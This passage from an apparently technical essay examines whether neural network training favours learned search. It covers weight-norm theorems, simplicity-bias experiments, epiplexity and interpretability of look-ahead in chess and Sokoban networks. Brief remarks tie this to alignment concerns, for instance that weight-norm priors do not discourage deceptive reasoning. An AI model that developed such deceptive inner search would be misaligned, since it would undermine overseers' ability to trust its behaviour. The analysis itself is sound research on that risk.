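This formula comes from estimating how many weights a network can lose. We replace each weight with a random number of scaled-down copies, possibly none, so that its average value stays the same. If weight i has n_i copies on average, the squared error is about Σ (θ_i s_i)² / n_i. Choosing the n_i to minimize the total number of copies for an error of ε gives R_lin² / ε² copies. If R_lin is 100 and ε is 0.1, a million weights are enough, however large the original network was.

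The estimate ignores interactions between deleted weights, so the theorem uses a more cautious measure, R(θ). For each hidden unit, it multiplies the absolute sizes of the incoming and outgoing weights by the largest values that can enter the unit and by a bound on how much later layers amplify its output. If r_ℓ is the total for layer ℓ, then, apart from similar terms for the first and last weight matrices,

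R(θ)^(2/3) = Σ r_ℓ^(2/3).

Jacot connects R to circuit size in both directions. Suppose networks can approximate f to within ε with R no larger than about ε^(1−ω), for some ω > 1.

- **From network to circuit:** Deleting weights leaves about R²/ε² of them, which gives a circuit with about ε^(−2ω) gates.
- **From circuit to network:** If f has circuits with about ε^(−ω) gates, networks with R of about ε^(1−ω) can imitate them. They replace AND with the minimum of two numbers, OR with the maximum and NOT with a change of sign. Because the circuit accepts only bits, the network evaluates it at grid points around the real input and averages the results.

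Converting a circuit into a network and back can therefore square the number of gates, so minimizing R guarantees a circuit with at most the square of the minimum number of gates, up to constants and logarithms. If 10,000 gates are enough, the guaranteed upper bound is about 100 million gates. The gap is much narrower for functions composed of a series of smooth steps. If each step has 12 inputs and three derivatives, Jacot's method guarantees a rate of 5, compared with an optimum of 4 and a worst case of 8.

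Both directions also involve the smoothness of f, because a network with small R cannot respond abruptly to small changes in its input. In the second direction, deep circuits also count as larger than they are, by a factor of ten for a circuit with 100 equal layers. Jacot thinks this is probably an artefact of the proof. If it isn't, a small R is even harder to combine with a long serial search.

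### Looped networks and program length

For looped networks, the smallest weight norm follows Kolmogorov complexity instead. Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, considers a transformer that applies one layer repeatedly until it signals that it has finished. Its memory grows by one position on every pass. The weights have constant precision, meaning that each is a multiple of some fixed δ, up to a fixed maximum. Let ‖θ‖^p stand for the sum of |θ_i|^p over all weights. With p = 2, this is the sum of squares that weight decay is meant to keep small. Then

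min ‖θ‖^p / δ^p ~ K(f) / log2 K(f),

where the minimum covers all networks of this kind that compute f, and "~" means that the ratio of the two sides approaches 1 as K(f) grows. A non-zero weight cannot be smaller than δ, so the left side is at least the number of non-zero weights, and equals it if they all have the minimum size.

The first half of the proof turns a network with N non-zero weights of minimum size into a program. Neurons with no non-zero incoming weights do nothing, so removing them leaves at most about N neurons and no weight matrix larger than about N × N. Recording the column of each non-zero weight takes log2 N bits. The rows, the values and the size of the network add only a fixed number of bits per weight. Adding a fixed program that simulates such networks gives a description of about N log2 N bits. K cannot be larger than that, so N must be at least about K / log2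 K.

The second half turns a program into a network. At constant precision, a weight's value can store only a few bits, but its position can store more. The non-zero entries of a b × b matrix with k of them can be arranged in b² choose k ways, enough to store about k log2(b²/k) bits. Musat picks b so that each non-zero entry stores close to log2 K bits when K is large. A small set of additional weights reads the matrix entry by entry and copies the program into memory, and a fixed interpreter then runs the program on the input. For large programs, these additional weights and the interpreter are negligible compared with the matrix.

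For a function with K = 2^20 bits, about a million, the formula gives a minimum of 2^20 / 20 ≈ 52,000 non-zero weights. The actual minimum may be considerably higher, because the formula is exact only in the limit. With the matrix size from Musat's proof, storing a program of this length takes about 390,000 non-zero entries. Even at 2^40 bits, the construction needs about twice as many as the formula gives. A better matrix size would reduce the excess for the 2^20-bit program, but real networks may be too small for the formula to be accurate.

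The formula does not include runtime, so the network can loop a trillion times without another weight. The construction is slow, and for a program of 2^20 bits the reader makes about 7 million passes before the interpreter starts.

Musat also shows that if training penalizes the weight norm, with a strength matched to the complexity of the task, the best possible weights compress the training data almost as well as the best combination of a short program and a record of its errors. The right strength depends on the unknown length of that combination, but only through its logarithm, so a rough estimate of the length is enough.

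### What each result implies for learned search

Musat reports that Mingard and colleagues proved in 2025 that when a two-layer network's weights can take only three values, its complexity corresponds to the length of a formula that joins a list of ANDs with ORs. Parity, the task of deciding whether a string contains an odd number of 1s, shows how much the architecture can matter. The gate counts assume four gates for each pair of bits combined. They only illustrate circuit size, because Jacot's theorem is about approximating real-valued functions.

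| Network | Related measure | Parity of 20 bits | Parity of 1,000 bits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two layers | length of an OR of ANDs | 524,288 terms | 2^999 terms |
| Many separate layers | circuit size | 76 gates | 3,996 gates |
| Looped | program length | one short loop | the same loop |

A brute-force search is also a short loop. In a looped network that can make any number of passes, the 200-bit search program from the earlier examples needs the same weights whether it tests a thousand candidates or 2^1000. In such a network, minimizing the weight norm favours search whenever minimizing K does, and neither discourages crude search or deceptive reasoning.

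Without loops, every test of a candidate needs its own gates, so a brute-force search takes more gates than a table of stored answers until the table holds tens of millions of answers. However, Jacot's guarantee is too loose to rule out brute force below that size. With a million answers, the table takes about 20 million gates and the search about a billion. The square of 20 million is 4 × 10^14, far more than a billion, so a network that minimizes R could in principle correspond to either circuit. The theorem is better evidence that minimizing R favors small circuits than of how strongly it favors them.

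Jacot observes that choosing the smallest circuit is a poor way to learn when the right program's running time far exceeds the length of its description. Brute-force search and the simulation of colliding spheres are both such programs. For the spheres, a loop-free network with small weights might learn only the shortcut of checking neighbours.

Practical looped networks also have a time ceiling, because they stop after a limited number of passes. Their weight norm penalizes program length while the ceiling limits runtime, much as in K^T. A looped network can also reuse one procedure for every subproblem, which matches johnswentworth's point about recursion. Vendrov's conclusion fits the single forward pass he had in mind, where weight decay may favour small circuits and the fixed number of layers rules out long searches.

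### From the smallest weights to trained weights

Both theorems describe the best possible weights, and neither shows that gradient descent finds them. An experiment by Shaw and colleagues shows how much the weights found by training can differ from the best ones. They trained transformers on parity and tested them on longer strings. They also used a compiler to construct weights that solve the task and have a short description.

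| Starting weights | Training objective | Description length of the model | Accuracy on longer strings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random | fit the data | – | 56.4% |
| Random | fit the data with a short description | 2.8 million bits | 60.4% |
| Constructed | fit the data with a short description | 870 bits | 100% |

All three models were perfect on the training data, and guessing would give about 50% accuracy on the longer strings. The constructed solution was about 3,000 times shorter and scored much better on the second objective, yet training from random weights did not come close to it. Training failed in a similar way in a simpler experiment, where a two-layer network only had to copy its input. An objective that rewards short programs therefore helps little if gradual adjustments to the weights do not lead to one.

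Jacot is more optimistic about circuits. If the best circuit is a sum of smaller ones, training might learn them one at a time, and the difficulty of training would depend on the largest part instead of the whole. Jacot's preliminary work suggests that training proceeds in such steps, but there is no proof yet. Search might not split into parts that can be learned separately, because it may be useless until most of them are in place.

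R(θ) also differs from the sum of squares that ordinary weight decay minimizes. Weight decay penalizes equally large weights equally, while R penalizes a weight more if it has more influence on the output. Doubling the weights into a hidden unit and halving the weights out of it usually changes the sum of squares, but not the unit's contribution to R. For deep, fully connected networks, Jacot notes that earlier work linked the sum of squares to a kind of rank, roughly the number of independent dimensions that the network passes from layer to layer. R would be difficult to minimize directly because it depends on worst-case amplification through the later layers. R_lin is easier to work with, but it lacks the two-sided bound.

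Musat's theorem covers the sum of squares, but it relies on evenly spaced weights. Networks usually train with floating-point numbers, which lie closer together near zero. A weight can be far smaller than δ and add almost nothing to the norm, so the norm no longer reflects how many weights are non-zero.

The theorem also doesn't support the argument from volume. Musat asked whether drawing weights at random would produce functions in roughly the proportions of the Solomonoff prior, which favours short programs. He considered looped networks of growing size whose weights are drawn independently from the same distribution. If the expected number of non-zero weights grows without limit, the chance of drawing a network with a small norm falls to zero. If the expected number stays finite, almost none of the networks ever produce any output. For networks with a billion weights, of which 1,000 are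 non-zero on average, his bound implies that at most 0.2% ever produce output or halt. The case where the number of non-zero weights grows without limit remains partly open, because networks with a large norm could still compute simple functions.

Musat contrasts this with findings that random weights favour simple functions in networks without loops. Sterkenburg warns against taking those findings as a sign of universal induction, because every learning method, including deep learning, depends on restrictive assumptions about the world.

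## Which functions gradient descent finds in experiments

Much of the evidence that random weights favour simple functions comes from networks small enough for researchers to list the output for every input. In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) used a feedforward network with seven binary inputs and one binary output. There are 2^7 = 128 possible combinations of inputs, so there are 2^128 possible functions, or about 3 × 10^38. They drew the weights at random up to ten billion times, without training, and counted how often each function came up.

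A few functions came up again and again in the ten billion draws. If all functions were equally likely, there would almost certainly have been no repeats. The r-th most common function had a probability of about 1/(89r), so the most common one accounted for roughly 1% of draws and the thousandth for about 1 in 89,000. If the pattern continues down to the rarest function, the probabilities span about 39 orders of magnitude.

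### Measuring simplicity by compression

Because no algorithm can compute K, these experiments use a substitute called Lempel–Ziv complexity, which is related to the methods behind common file-compression programs. It treats the table as a string of n = 128 digits, reads through it and counts the distinct patterns it meets, once forwards and once backwards:

C(f) = log2 n × (N_forwards + N_backwards) / 2.

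A table that contains only 0s or only 1s gets the minimum score, log2 128 = 7. All the common functions had low scores. The results agreed with a bound of the form

P(f) ≤ 2^(−a × C(f) + b),

where the constants a and b depend on the network but not on the function. The bound imitates a theorem of Levin's about universal computers, which states that a random program outputs x with a probability of 2^(−K(x)), up to a constant factor. The network version gives only an upper limit. Complex functions have to be rare, but a simple function can be rare too.

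Mingard, Valle-Pérez, Skalse and Louis (2021) tested whether training picks different functions from random sampling, using image datasets and film reviews. They compared the probability that gradient descent finds a function with the probability that random weights produce it, counting only weights that fit the training data. The two probabilities were close, according to the summary in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2023). The second probability was calculated from a theory of infinitely wide networks, because drawing random weights until some fit an image dataset is infeasible.

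### Turning the bias down

Simple functions might be common in these networks without being the reason the networks generalize. To test this, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, looked for a way to change the strength of the bias toward simple functions. They used networks with ten layers of 40 units and the activation function tanh, which turns a unit's total input into an output between −1 and 1. If the initial weights of such a network are large, it enters a "chaotic" regime in which every layer amplifies small differences between inputs. In the limit of infinite depth and infinitely large weights, all functions become equally likely.

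For each target function, the researchers trained networks from 1,000 random starting points. Each network trained on 64 of the function's 128 answers until it got them all right, and was then tested on the other 64. About 2 × 10^19 functions fit any such training set, and a learner that picks one of them at random does no better than chance on the test.

When the initial weights had a standard deviation of 1, the networks did well on simple targets, and the function they found most often was usually simpler than the target. With a standard deviation of 8, they typically found functions more complex than the target and did much worse on simple targets. Both kinds of network did badly on very complex targets. In a related test with 100 training answers and 10,000 samples, the networks with a standard deviation of 1 never found a function with a complexity score much above 70, and those with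 a standard deviation of 8 never found one much below 70.

Even the chaotic network had a strong preference for simplicity. Its simplest functions were about 10^25 times as likely as the average function. This was not enough, because there are so many complex functions. The number of functions with complexity K grows as 2^K, so if each has a probability proportional to 2^(−αK), their total probability is proportional to

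2^K × 2^(−αK) = 2^((1−α)K).

At α = 1 the two effects cancel, and the network is about equally likely to produce a function at each level of complexity. At α = 0.9, any one function with K = 20 is 2^90 times as likely as any one function with K = 120, but the functions with K = 120 are together about a thousand times as likely as those with K = 20.

Mingard and colleagues also predicted the outcome of training without simulating it. Let P(K) be the probability that random weights give a function of complexity K, and let ε(K) be the share of all inputs that the best functions of that complexity get wrong. After m training examples, the predicted probability of ending up at complexity K is proportional to

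P(K) × (1 − ε(K))^m.

A function that is wrong on 10% of inputs has about a 0.1% chance of fitting 64 random examples, so the data quickly eliminate functions that are too simple. The formula matched the main trends in the trained networks across several targets and training-set sizes. On MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs), larger initial weights and extra layers also made generalization worse. The researchers could not calculate the full prediction for these datasets, so this is weaker evidence for the same mechanism.

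### Small tables cannot separate K from Kt

If a table has a low Lempel–Ziv score, a short program can store the compressed table and unpack it quickly, so K, Kt and K^T are all small. Printing 128 digits takes at least 2^7 steps, and unpacking might take 2^12, so the runtime term in Kt adds perhaps 7 to 12 bits for every compressible table and barely changes how they rank.

K can be much lower than Kt for a table whose only short program is slow. For example, suppose a 40-bit program runs for 2^60 steps and prints a table of 128 digits with no visible pattern. The table's K is at most 40 bits, while its Kt could be as high as 100. Lempel–Ziv complexity detects only repeated patterns, so it would give this table about the same score as a record of coin tosses. If networks produced such tables unusually often, that would be evidence for K over Kt, but nobody would recognize the tables.

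Circuit size fits these findings about as well. Valle Pérez and colleagues found that a function's probability also correlates with the size of the smallest Boolean expression for it, a formula made of ANDs, ORs and NOTs. Such a formula is a circuit in which each gate's output is used at most once. The measures also correlated with each other on these tables, although they differed in which regularities they detected.

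### Short, fast programs that training misses

Mingard and colleagues tried to produce one simple function on five inputs that never came up in 10^8 random draws. Its 32 outputs are "1001" repeated eight times. If the inputs are listed in numerical order, it outputs 1 when the last two inputs are equal, which a few gates can compute. The function is much rarer than its simplicity would allow. Its absence doesn't show that it is rarer than average, because if all 2^32 functions were equally likely, each would come up only about once in four billion draws. Their ordinary simple target, "0011" repeated eight times, just copies the fourth input.

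Checking whether two bits are equal is two-bit parity with the answer reversed. Networks also have trouble learning parity on more bits, and Mingard and colleagues report that they can do worse than chance on inputs left out of the training data. This is plausibly because changing any one bit reverses the correct answer, so a network that gives similar inputs similar answers will tend to be wrong about an input whose nearest neighbours were in the training set.

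Parity is easy by all the measures defined so far, yet the transformers that Shaw and colleagues trained on it failed on longer strings. Gradient descent needs small changes that reduce the error, but on parity the error doesn't fall until the whole computation is nearly in place. A network that correctly combines 19 of 20 bits still does no better than chance, because the last bit reverses the answer half the time.

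A task can become easier if its partial solutions count. Ren, Wang and Lee (2026), in *Algorithmic Separation between Constant-Depth and Logarithmic-Depth Neural Networks*, write each input as +1 or −1, so that the parity of a group of inputs is their product. For eight inputs, an example of their target functions is a weighted sum of

- the pairs x1x2, x3x4, x5x6 and x7x8,
- the quadruples x1x2x3x4 and x5x6x7x8,
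- the product of all eight.

The first layer can find the pairs because each one correlates with the target. The next layer multiplies pairs the first has found, and so on. With 1,024 inputs there are 2^1024 possible products, but the first step only has to consider about 524,000 pairs. Ren and colleagues prove that a network whose depth grows with the logarithm of the number of inputs can learn such functions efficiently. They also prove that networks with a fixed number of layers, smooth activation functions and moderately sized weights cannot even approximate these targets once the number of inputs is large.

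The product of all eight inputs is parity. The other terms make the program longer and the circuit larger, but they also make the function learnable by this method. The theorem does not cover parity on many inputs by itself. Adding to a function's complexity can therefore make it easier to learn, which one could not predict from the finished program's length or runtime. The training method in the proof adjusts the network layer by layer, one coordinate at a time, so the theorem does not show that ordinary gradient descent would succeed.

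### Data that are short to generate but hard to predict

Parity is hard for gradient descent but easy for other algorithms. Some data are hard for every fast algorithm. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, divide the information in data into a part that a learner with limited computation can model and a part that looks random to it. Consider all programs P that can assign probabilities to the data X, and generate samples, within T steps. Let P* be the one that minimizes

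|P| + E[log2 1/P(X)],

the length of the program plus the expected number of bits needed to record the data with its help. The length of P* is the *epiplexity* of X, S_T(X), and the remaining bits are its time-bounded entropy, H_T(X). Coin tosses have high entropy and almost no epiplexity, because a trivial program gives the best possible predictions. A repeating pattern has little of either.

A pseudorandom generator stretches a short random seed into a long string that no polynomial-time test can distinguish from coin tosses. Finzi and colleagues prove that if such generators exist, their output has nearly the maximum entropy for polynomial-time learners and almost no epiplexity. Yet its K, Kt and K^T are all far smaller than its length. Suppose a 5,000-bit generator turns a 128-bit seed into a million bits in 2^30 steps. Then K is at most about 5,128 bits, the same bound holds for K^T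 if T allows 2^30 steps, and Kt is at most about 5,158. Gradient descent on a network of practical size still cannot learn to predict the string, because it is a polynomial-time algorithm.

A small circuit doesn't guarantee that training will succeed. The random-number generator in Jax, a machine learning library, encrypts the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on, using the seed as the key. A circuit with the key built in can compute any block of the output without computing the earlier ones.

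Kt gives some indication of the difficulty, because universal search takes about 2^Kt steps. Even a search that started with the generator's code would have to try up to 2^128 seeds, or about 3 × 10^38, while Finzi and colleagues estimate that training Llama 3 70B took about 10^25 operations. But gradient descent finds language models whose Kt is almost certainly far above 5,158 bits. A low Kt is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a function to be learnable.

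### Cellular automata

Finzi and colleagues trained language models on cellular automata, in which a row of cells, each 0 or 1, changes step by step. A rule determines each cell's next value from its current value and those of its two neighbours. There are 256 such rules, so 8 bits are enough to specify one. Given a random starting row of 64 cells, the models had to predict the row after 48 steps.

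| Rule | What happened in training | Entropy | Epiplexity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 15 | error quickly reached its minimum | low | low |
| 30 | no progress | maximal | none |
| 54 | slow, continued progress | medium | high |

Each of the three rules takes 64 × 48 = 3,072 updates to simulate, with a program of about the same length. Rule 15 is easy because it has a shortcut. It gives each cell the opposite of its left neighbour's value, so after 48 steps the reversals cancel and, apart from effects at the ends of the row, each cell holds the value that began 48 places to its left. A circuit for this needs hardly any gates. A circuit for rule 30 could be fairly small, about 15,000 gates at five per update, but its 48 steps have to happen in sequence. In another experiment, a model learned to predict eight steps of rule 30 as well as possible. This suggests that the number of sequential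 steps was the obstacle in the 48-step task, as it would be under a time ceiling, although the experiments also differed in other ways.

The same rule was harder to learn backwards. When models had to infer the starting row from the row eight steps later, their predictions still fell short of the best possible ones. The two directions have almost the same Kolmogorov complexity, because a short program can invert the rule by trying every starting row and running the rule forwards from each. Training did not find this brute-force search or anything equally accurate.

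Training came closer to brute force when the search was small. Finzi and colleagues hid h bits of a 32-cell starting row and had models predict the row after four steps of rule 30. The models eventually made the best possible predictions, but the computation they needed grew exponentially with h. The researchers note that this is what one would expect if the model ran all 2^h possibilities and eliminated those that did not match the cells revealed so far. They inferred this from the amount of computation, not from the models' weights. If they are right, each extra hidden bit doubles the work, in line with circuit size, but raises Kt by only one bit.

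Rule 54 shows how the best program can change with the computing budget. Its patterns include gliders, shapes that travel along the row and collide predictably. A model that must give the final row directly can learn these shapes and their collisions, which takes a longer program but less computation than simulating every step. A model that writes out the intermediate rows can use the short simulation program. On small budgets, the direct models gave the shorter total description of model and data, and their epiplexity rose as they learned more about the patterns. Above a certain budget, the step-by-step models abruptly began to give the shorter description, and epiplexity fell.

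This resembles K^T, in which the shortest program gets shorter as the time limit rises. However, the researchers chose the best type and size of model at each budget, so the result does not show that gradient descent would make the same switch within one network. Their measurements also depend on training. The simpler of their two methods estimates epiplexity as the area between the error curve during training and its final level. If gradient descent misses a pattern that a fast program could use, this method counts the pattern as randomness.

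### Different activation functions and amounts of data

The preference for simple functions comes partly from how engineers build networks. Many networks use the activation function ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) used an outer training process to design new activation functions for more than 20 datasets, judging each function by how well networks newly trained with it generalized.

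For classifying images, the new activation functions were hardly better than ReLU, and some closely resembled an existing smooth variant of it. When networks had to output the class as a number instead of choosing it from a list, the new activation functions were clearly better, and the networks learned more complex functions. The best bias for the same images therefore depended on the form of the answer. On 16 tabular datasets, ReLU networks usually did worse than decision trees, and changing the activation functions removed the gap.

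Teney and colleagues measure complexity by how much a network's output rises and falls along straight lines between training examples. This differs from both program length and runtime. A wave that oscillates a thousand times has a short, fast program but a high score on this measure. Their results show that standard networks are biased against functions with abrupt or repeated changes, which could explain some of the trouble with parity without reference to K.

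The amount of data matters as well. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as choosing the model p with the lowest value of

L(p) + N × D(p),

where L(p) is the length of the model, N the number of examples and D(p) the extra bits per example caused by imperfect predictions. If a crude rule takes 100 bits and wastes 0.2 bits per example, while an accurate one takes 5,000 bits and wastes none, the accurate rule wins after 24,500 examples. They tested this on images of digits in which colour was an easy but unreliable clue, shape a reliable one, and small watermarks a very informative clue that required memorizing many patterns. As the data increased, networks moved from simpler to more complex clues in the order the theory predicted.

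Marty and colleagues estimate L(p) from how networks learn, so a clue that takes a network a long time to learn gets a high L(p), even if a short program exists for it. Their experiment shows that this estimate predicts which clue a network will use, and that more data can justify a more complicated solution. It does not show that networks minimize K. By the same reasoning, a network might prefer a shortcut to a general search procedure until there is enough data to make up for the procedure's greater length.

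### Arguments from good generalization

Another approach is to infer a network's bias from how well it generalizes. In *Musings on the Speed Prior*, Hubinger uses "double descent" as evidence against speed priors. As a network gets larger, its errors on new data first fall, then rise to a peak around the size at which it can just fit the training data, and then fall again. A larger network takes more computation, so the fastest network that fits the data is at the peak, where it generalizes worst.

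The argument depends on whether speed is measured by total operations or by serial time. A commenter replied that double-descent experiments vary the width of the layers, which barely affects speed. Widening ten layers from 40 units to 400 raises the number of multiplications from about 16,000 to about 1.6 million. But the number of layers stays the same, and if each unit adds its inputs in parallel pairs, the sum takes nine rounds instead of six. Hubinger himself suggested measuring speed by depth, since language models perform about equally well over a wide range of shapes. Double descent is therefore evidence that gradient descent does not favor the network with the fewest operations, but it is not evidence against a limit on serial time.

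Even the first conclusion applies only to the size of the network, not the function it learns. A wide network can compute a function that has a small circuit, and Mingard and colleagues cite work in which networks performed equally well after losing more than 90% of their parameters. At the double descent peak, a network can barely fit the data, so few solutions are available and any bias among them has little effect. A larger network has many solutions, and training might find one with a smaller circuit. Double descent also occurs in statistical methods other than neural networks, which suggests that it has more to do with fitting capacity than with speed.

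Good generalization also does not show that training minimizes K. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) point out in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* that the classical theorems concern the simplicity of a whole class of models, meaning limits on what the class can fit. They argue that no theorem connects good predictions to the simplicity of the individual model that training selects, which is the kind of simplicity recent explanations of deep learning appeal to. These explanations rest on an assumption about the world, which the word "simplicity" makes look like an established principle.

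A small calculation shows the difference. Suppose someone lists 1,000 functions before seeing any data, and one of them fits 100 random examples perfectly. With 99% confidence, its error rate on new examples is at most

(ln 1000 + ln 100) / 100 ≈ 12%.

This is true even if every function on the list is extremely complex. A more general version replaces ln 1000 with ln(1/P(f)), where P is any probability distribution chosen in advance. The guarantee is good for the functions that P favours, whether they are simple or complicated.

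Mingard and colleagues accept that no bias helps on average over all possible targets. They claim that real data have structure and that networks favour functions with similar structure. The experiments with chaotic networks support this, since weakening the bias hurt performance mainly on simple targets. The objection from Sterkenburg and colleagues applies to inferring a preference for short programs from the success of deep learning, because a preference for smooth functions or small circuits could explain the same success.

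### How well each measure fits

The table compares the result each measure would predict with the actual result. "Too easy" means that the function is simple by that measure, but training failed or had difficulty.

| Measure | Small random tables | Parity | Pseudorandom output | 48 steps of rule 30 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| K | fits | too easy | too easy | too easy |
| Kt | fits | too easy | too easy, although brute force would take too long | too easy |
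| K^T | fits | too easy | too easy | fits if the limit is below 48 sequential updates |
| Circuit size | fits | too easy | too easy for generators like the one in Jax | too easy, but correctly rates rule 15 as easier |
| Ease of learning by local steps | does not apply, as there is no training | fits | fits | fits |

These experiments don't favour Kt over K. The small tables cannot distinguish them, and the harder examples count against both. K^T has better support, because rule 30 became unlearnable when it needed many sequential steps and rule 54 had different best programs at different budgets. Circuit size has the advantage of reflecting shortcuts, such as the one for rule 15, and of growing with every extra candidate in a brute-force search. But none of these measures accounts for how hard it is to find the program or circuit, which is what makes parity and pseudorandom data difficult.

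Ease of learning by local steps fits best, but partly because it is loosely defined. If the only evidence that a function is hard to reach is that training failed to reach it, the explanation is circular. Ren and colleagues' condition avoids this because one can check before training whether a function's large terms are built from smaller ones. Random sampling involves no steps, so the bias toward simple tables it shows needs a separate explanation in the network's design. Gradient descent seems to start with many simple functions within easy reach, and the structure of the task then determines which complex functions it can build from them.

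Search procedures differ in how well they can develop this way. A maze solver that can search only one square outward solves the shortest mazes, and each further step lets it solve longer ones. A program that tries every possible password gains nothing from a checker that gets most of the characters right if only the complete password opens the lock.

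## What search looks like inside trained networks

Researchers test whether gradient descent builds search procedures by examining activations, the numbers that a network's units produce while it processes an input. A probe is a small model that predicts something, such as a future move, from these numbers. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain that information, though the network might not use it. Researchers therefore also change the activations and check whether the output changes as expected.

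### Look-ahead in the Leela chess network

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that combines a neural network with an external tree search. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur et al., 2024) studies only the network that proposes moves, without the tree search. This network is a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million parameters. It has separate activations for each of the 64 squares, and attention heads pass information between squares. With one forward pass per move, it reaches a rating of over 2600 on Lichess.

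The researchers count each player's turn as a move, so the third move is the player's answer to the opponent's reply. They selected 22,500 puzzles that Leela solves and a weaker version does not, since these are more likely to need look-ahead. For each puzzle, they found a slightly altered board that changed Leela's choice but hardly affected the weaker network. They then ran Leela on the original board, replacing one square's activations with those from the altered board.

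In layer 10, doing this to the square where the third move would land had an average effect equivalent to cutting the correct first move's probability from 50% to 13%. Excluding the altered square and the first move's destination, the next most sensitive square had an effect equivalent to a drop from 50% to only about 37%. A probe predicted where the third move would land with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for the same kind of probe on an untrained network.

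One attention head often passes information from the third move's destination back to the first move's. The network has about 1.5 million numbers that control connections like this, and Jenner and colleagues set only this one to zero. In more than 10% of the puzzles, the effect was at least as large as a drop from 50% to 18% in the probability the network gave the correct move.

These tests follow a single line of play, so they show look-ahead but not a comparison of candidate moves. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) looked for such a comparison in 609 puzzles where Leela rated two first moves about equally. Disrupting the third move of one line often raised the probability of the other line's first move, as expected if the network compares the two lines. In longer puzzles, the fifth and seventh moves also had effects, though these weakened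 with distance. Cruz could not rule out sophisticated pattern matching as the explanation.

The network cannot examine every line seven moves deep. With about 30 legal moves per position, there are 30^7, or about 2 × 10^10, such lines. A forward pass performs very roughly 109 million × 64 = 7 × 10^9 multiplications, which is less than one per line. Learned patterns must exclude nearly all these lines.

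Learned preferences can also override the look-ahead. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) read off the move Leela would choose if it stopped after each layer. In their tournament, Leela's rating rose from about 1,000 after layer 5 to 1,670 after layer 13 and 2,268 at the end. But they found 8,648 puzzles in which an intermediate layer chose the winning move and the final output did not. Jenner and colleagues' tests gave similar results on these puzzles, so the look-ahead was still working.

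The late layers favour safer moves, and 87% of the lost solutions involve a sacrifice. When Sandmann and colleagues altered the activations at layer 13 to put less weight on the opponent's threats, the network solved 71.7% of these puzzles. In a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change led the network to solve 519 more but fail 129 that it had solved before.

The training objective did not favor the safer moves. Leela's policy learns to match the results of a tree search, which would have put an average of 93% of its weight on the correct move. Leela also has an output that predicts the result of the game, and in 97% of the puzzles it rates the position after the correct move above the position after the move the policy network chose. In those puzzles, the policy network does not return the best move by Leela's own evaluation, so it does not meet Hubinger and colleagues' definition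 of an optimizer, even though it contains look-ahead.

### Chess without a search tree

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) replaced the search tree in chess with a learned evaluation. They trained a transformer on the evaluations of Stockfish, a strong engine that uses search. They consider naive search intractable in chess and memorization futile even for large models.

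Their program still compares candidates by evaluating the result of every legal move and picking the best, according to *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026). Picking the best of 30 moves takes about 5 bits of search in the units of Hubinger and colleagues' toy model. Any information about later moves has to come from the evaluation, which the network might produce by looking ahead internally. Jenner and colleagues raise this possibility because the network resembles Leela in design and strength, but they did not test it.

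Newer chess networks can choose a move in a single forward pass. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) describes one that recognizes a fortress, a position in which the weaker side can hold out indefinitely. Looking seven moves ahead would not be enough to identify a fortress, so the network probably relies on a learned pattern. *Beyond Search-Imitation* estimates that such programs play at up to human master level and argues that the evidence does not support calling them "grandmaster".

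### Plans in Sokoban agents

In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto targets but cannot pull them, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. The most-studied Sokoban agent has about 1.3 million parameters. It is a looped network that applies the same three layers three times before each move, which gives nine layers of sequential computation, and carries its activations over to the next move. It learned by reinforcement learning and was not given a model of how the game works.

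In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained probes to predict, for each square, how the agent would next enter it and which way a box would next leave it. Together, these predictions map the agent's plan. They then built levels with a short and a long route and changed the activations to represent the long one. Making this change in the third layer caused the agent to take the long route itself in 98.8% of attempts and to push a box along it in 80.6%. With changes of similar size based on random probes, the rates were 27.8% and 4.1%.

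The plans also improve when the agent has more time to compute. When Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for five steps, which gave it 15 extra passes through its layers, the plan came closer to what the agent eventually did. Agents began to benefit from such pauses at about the point in training when the plans became readable.

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, found that six extra thinking steps at the start raised the agent's success rate by 4.7%, while more than 16 made it slightly worse. Without the extra thinking steps, the agent sometimes walks in a circle before it touches a box, even though every step is penalized. The six thinking steps removed about 75% of these early circles. In another experiment, agents that could wait at a lower penalty than moving replaced much of their circling with waiting.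 During training, the extra computation had evidently gained the agent more reward than it lost through the additional steps.

At that stage, Taufeeque and colleagues concluded, with low confidence, that the agent did not search by comparing plans. They found no record of each plan's value, and the benefit of thinking time did not correlate with the number of positions that the route-finding algorithm A* had to explore. In their 2025 paper on path channels, most of the same researchers examined the weights directly and found a mechanism for choosing between routes. Their earlier failure to find search was therefore weak evidence that the agent did not search.

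The mechanism works in four stages:

1. The network marks possible moves next to boxes, targets and the player.
2. Small sets of weights extend these marks one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative activations, which spread back along a blocked route and erase it.
4. Where two routes conflict, each suppresses the other until the stronger one remains.

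Taufeeque and colleagues tested the last stage on a level with two equally good routes. Both were active at first, and then one displaced the other. When they removed the connections through which the routes suppress each other, both stayed active. Repeatedly erasing the memory in the 59 channels that store routes lowered the solve rate by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%, compared with 41.3% for 37 randomly chosen route channels.

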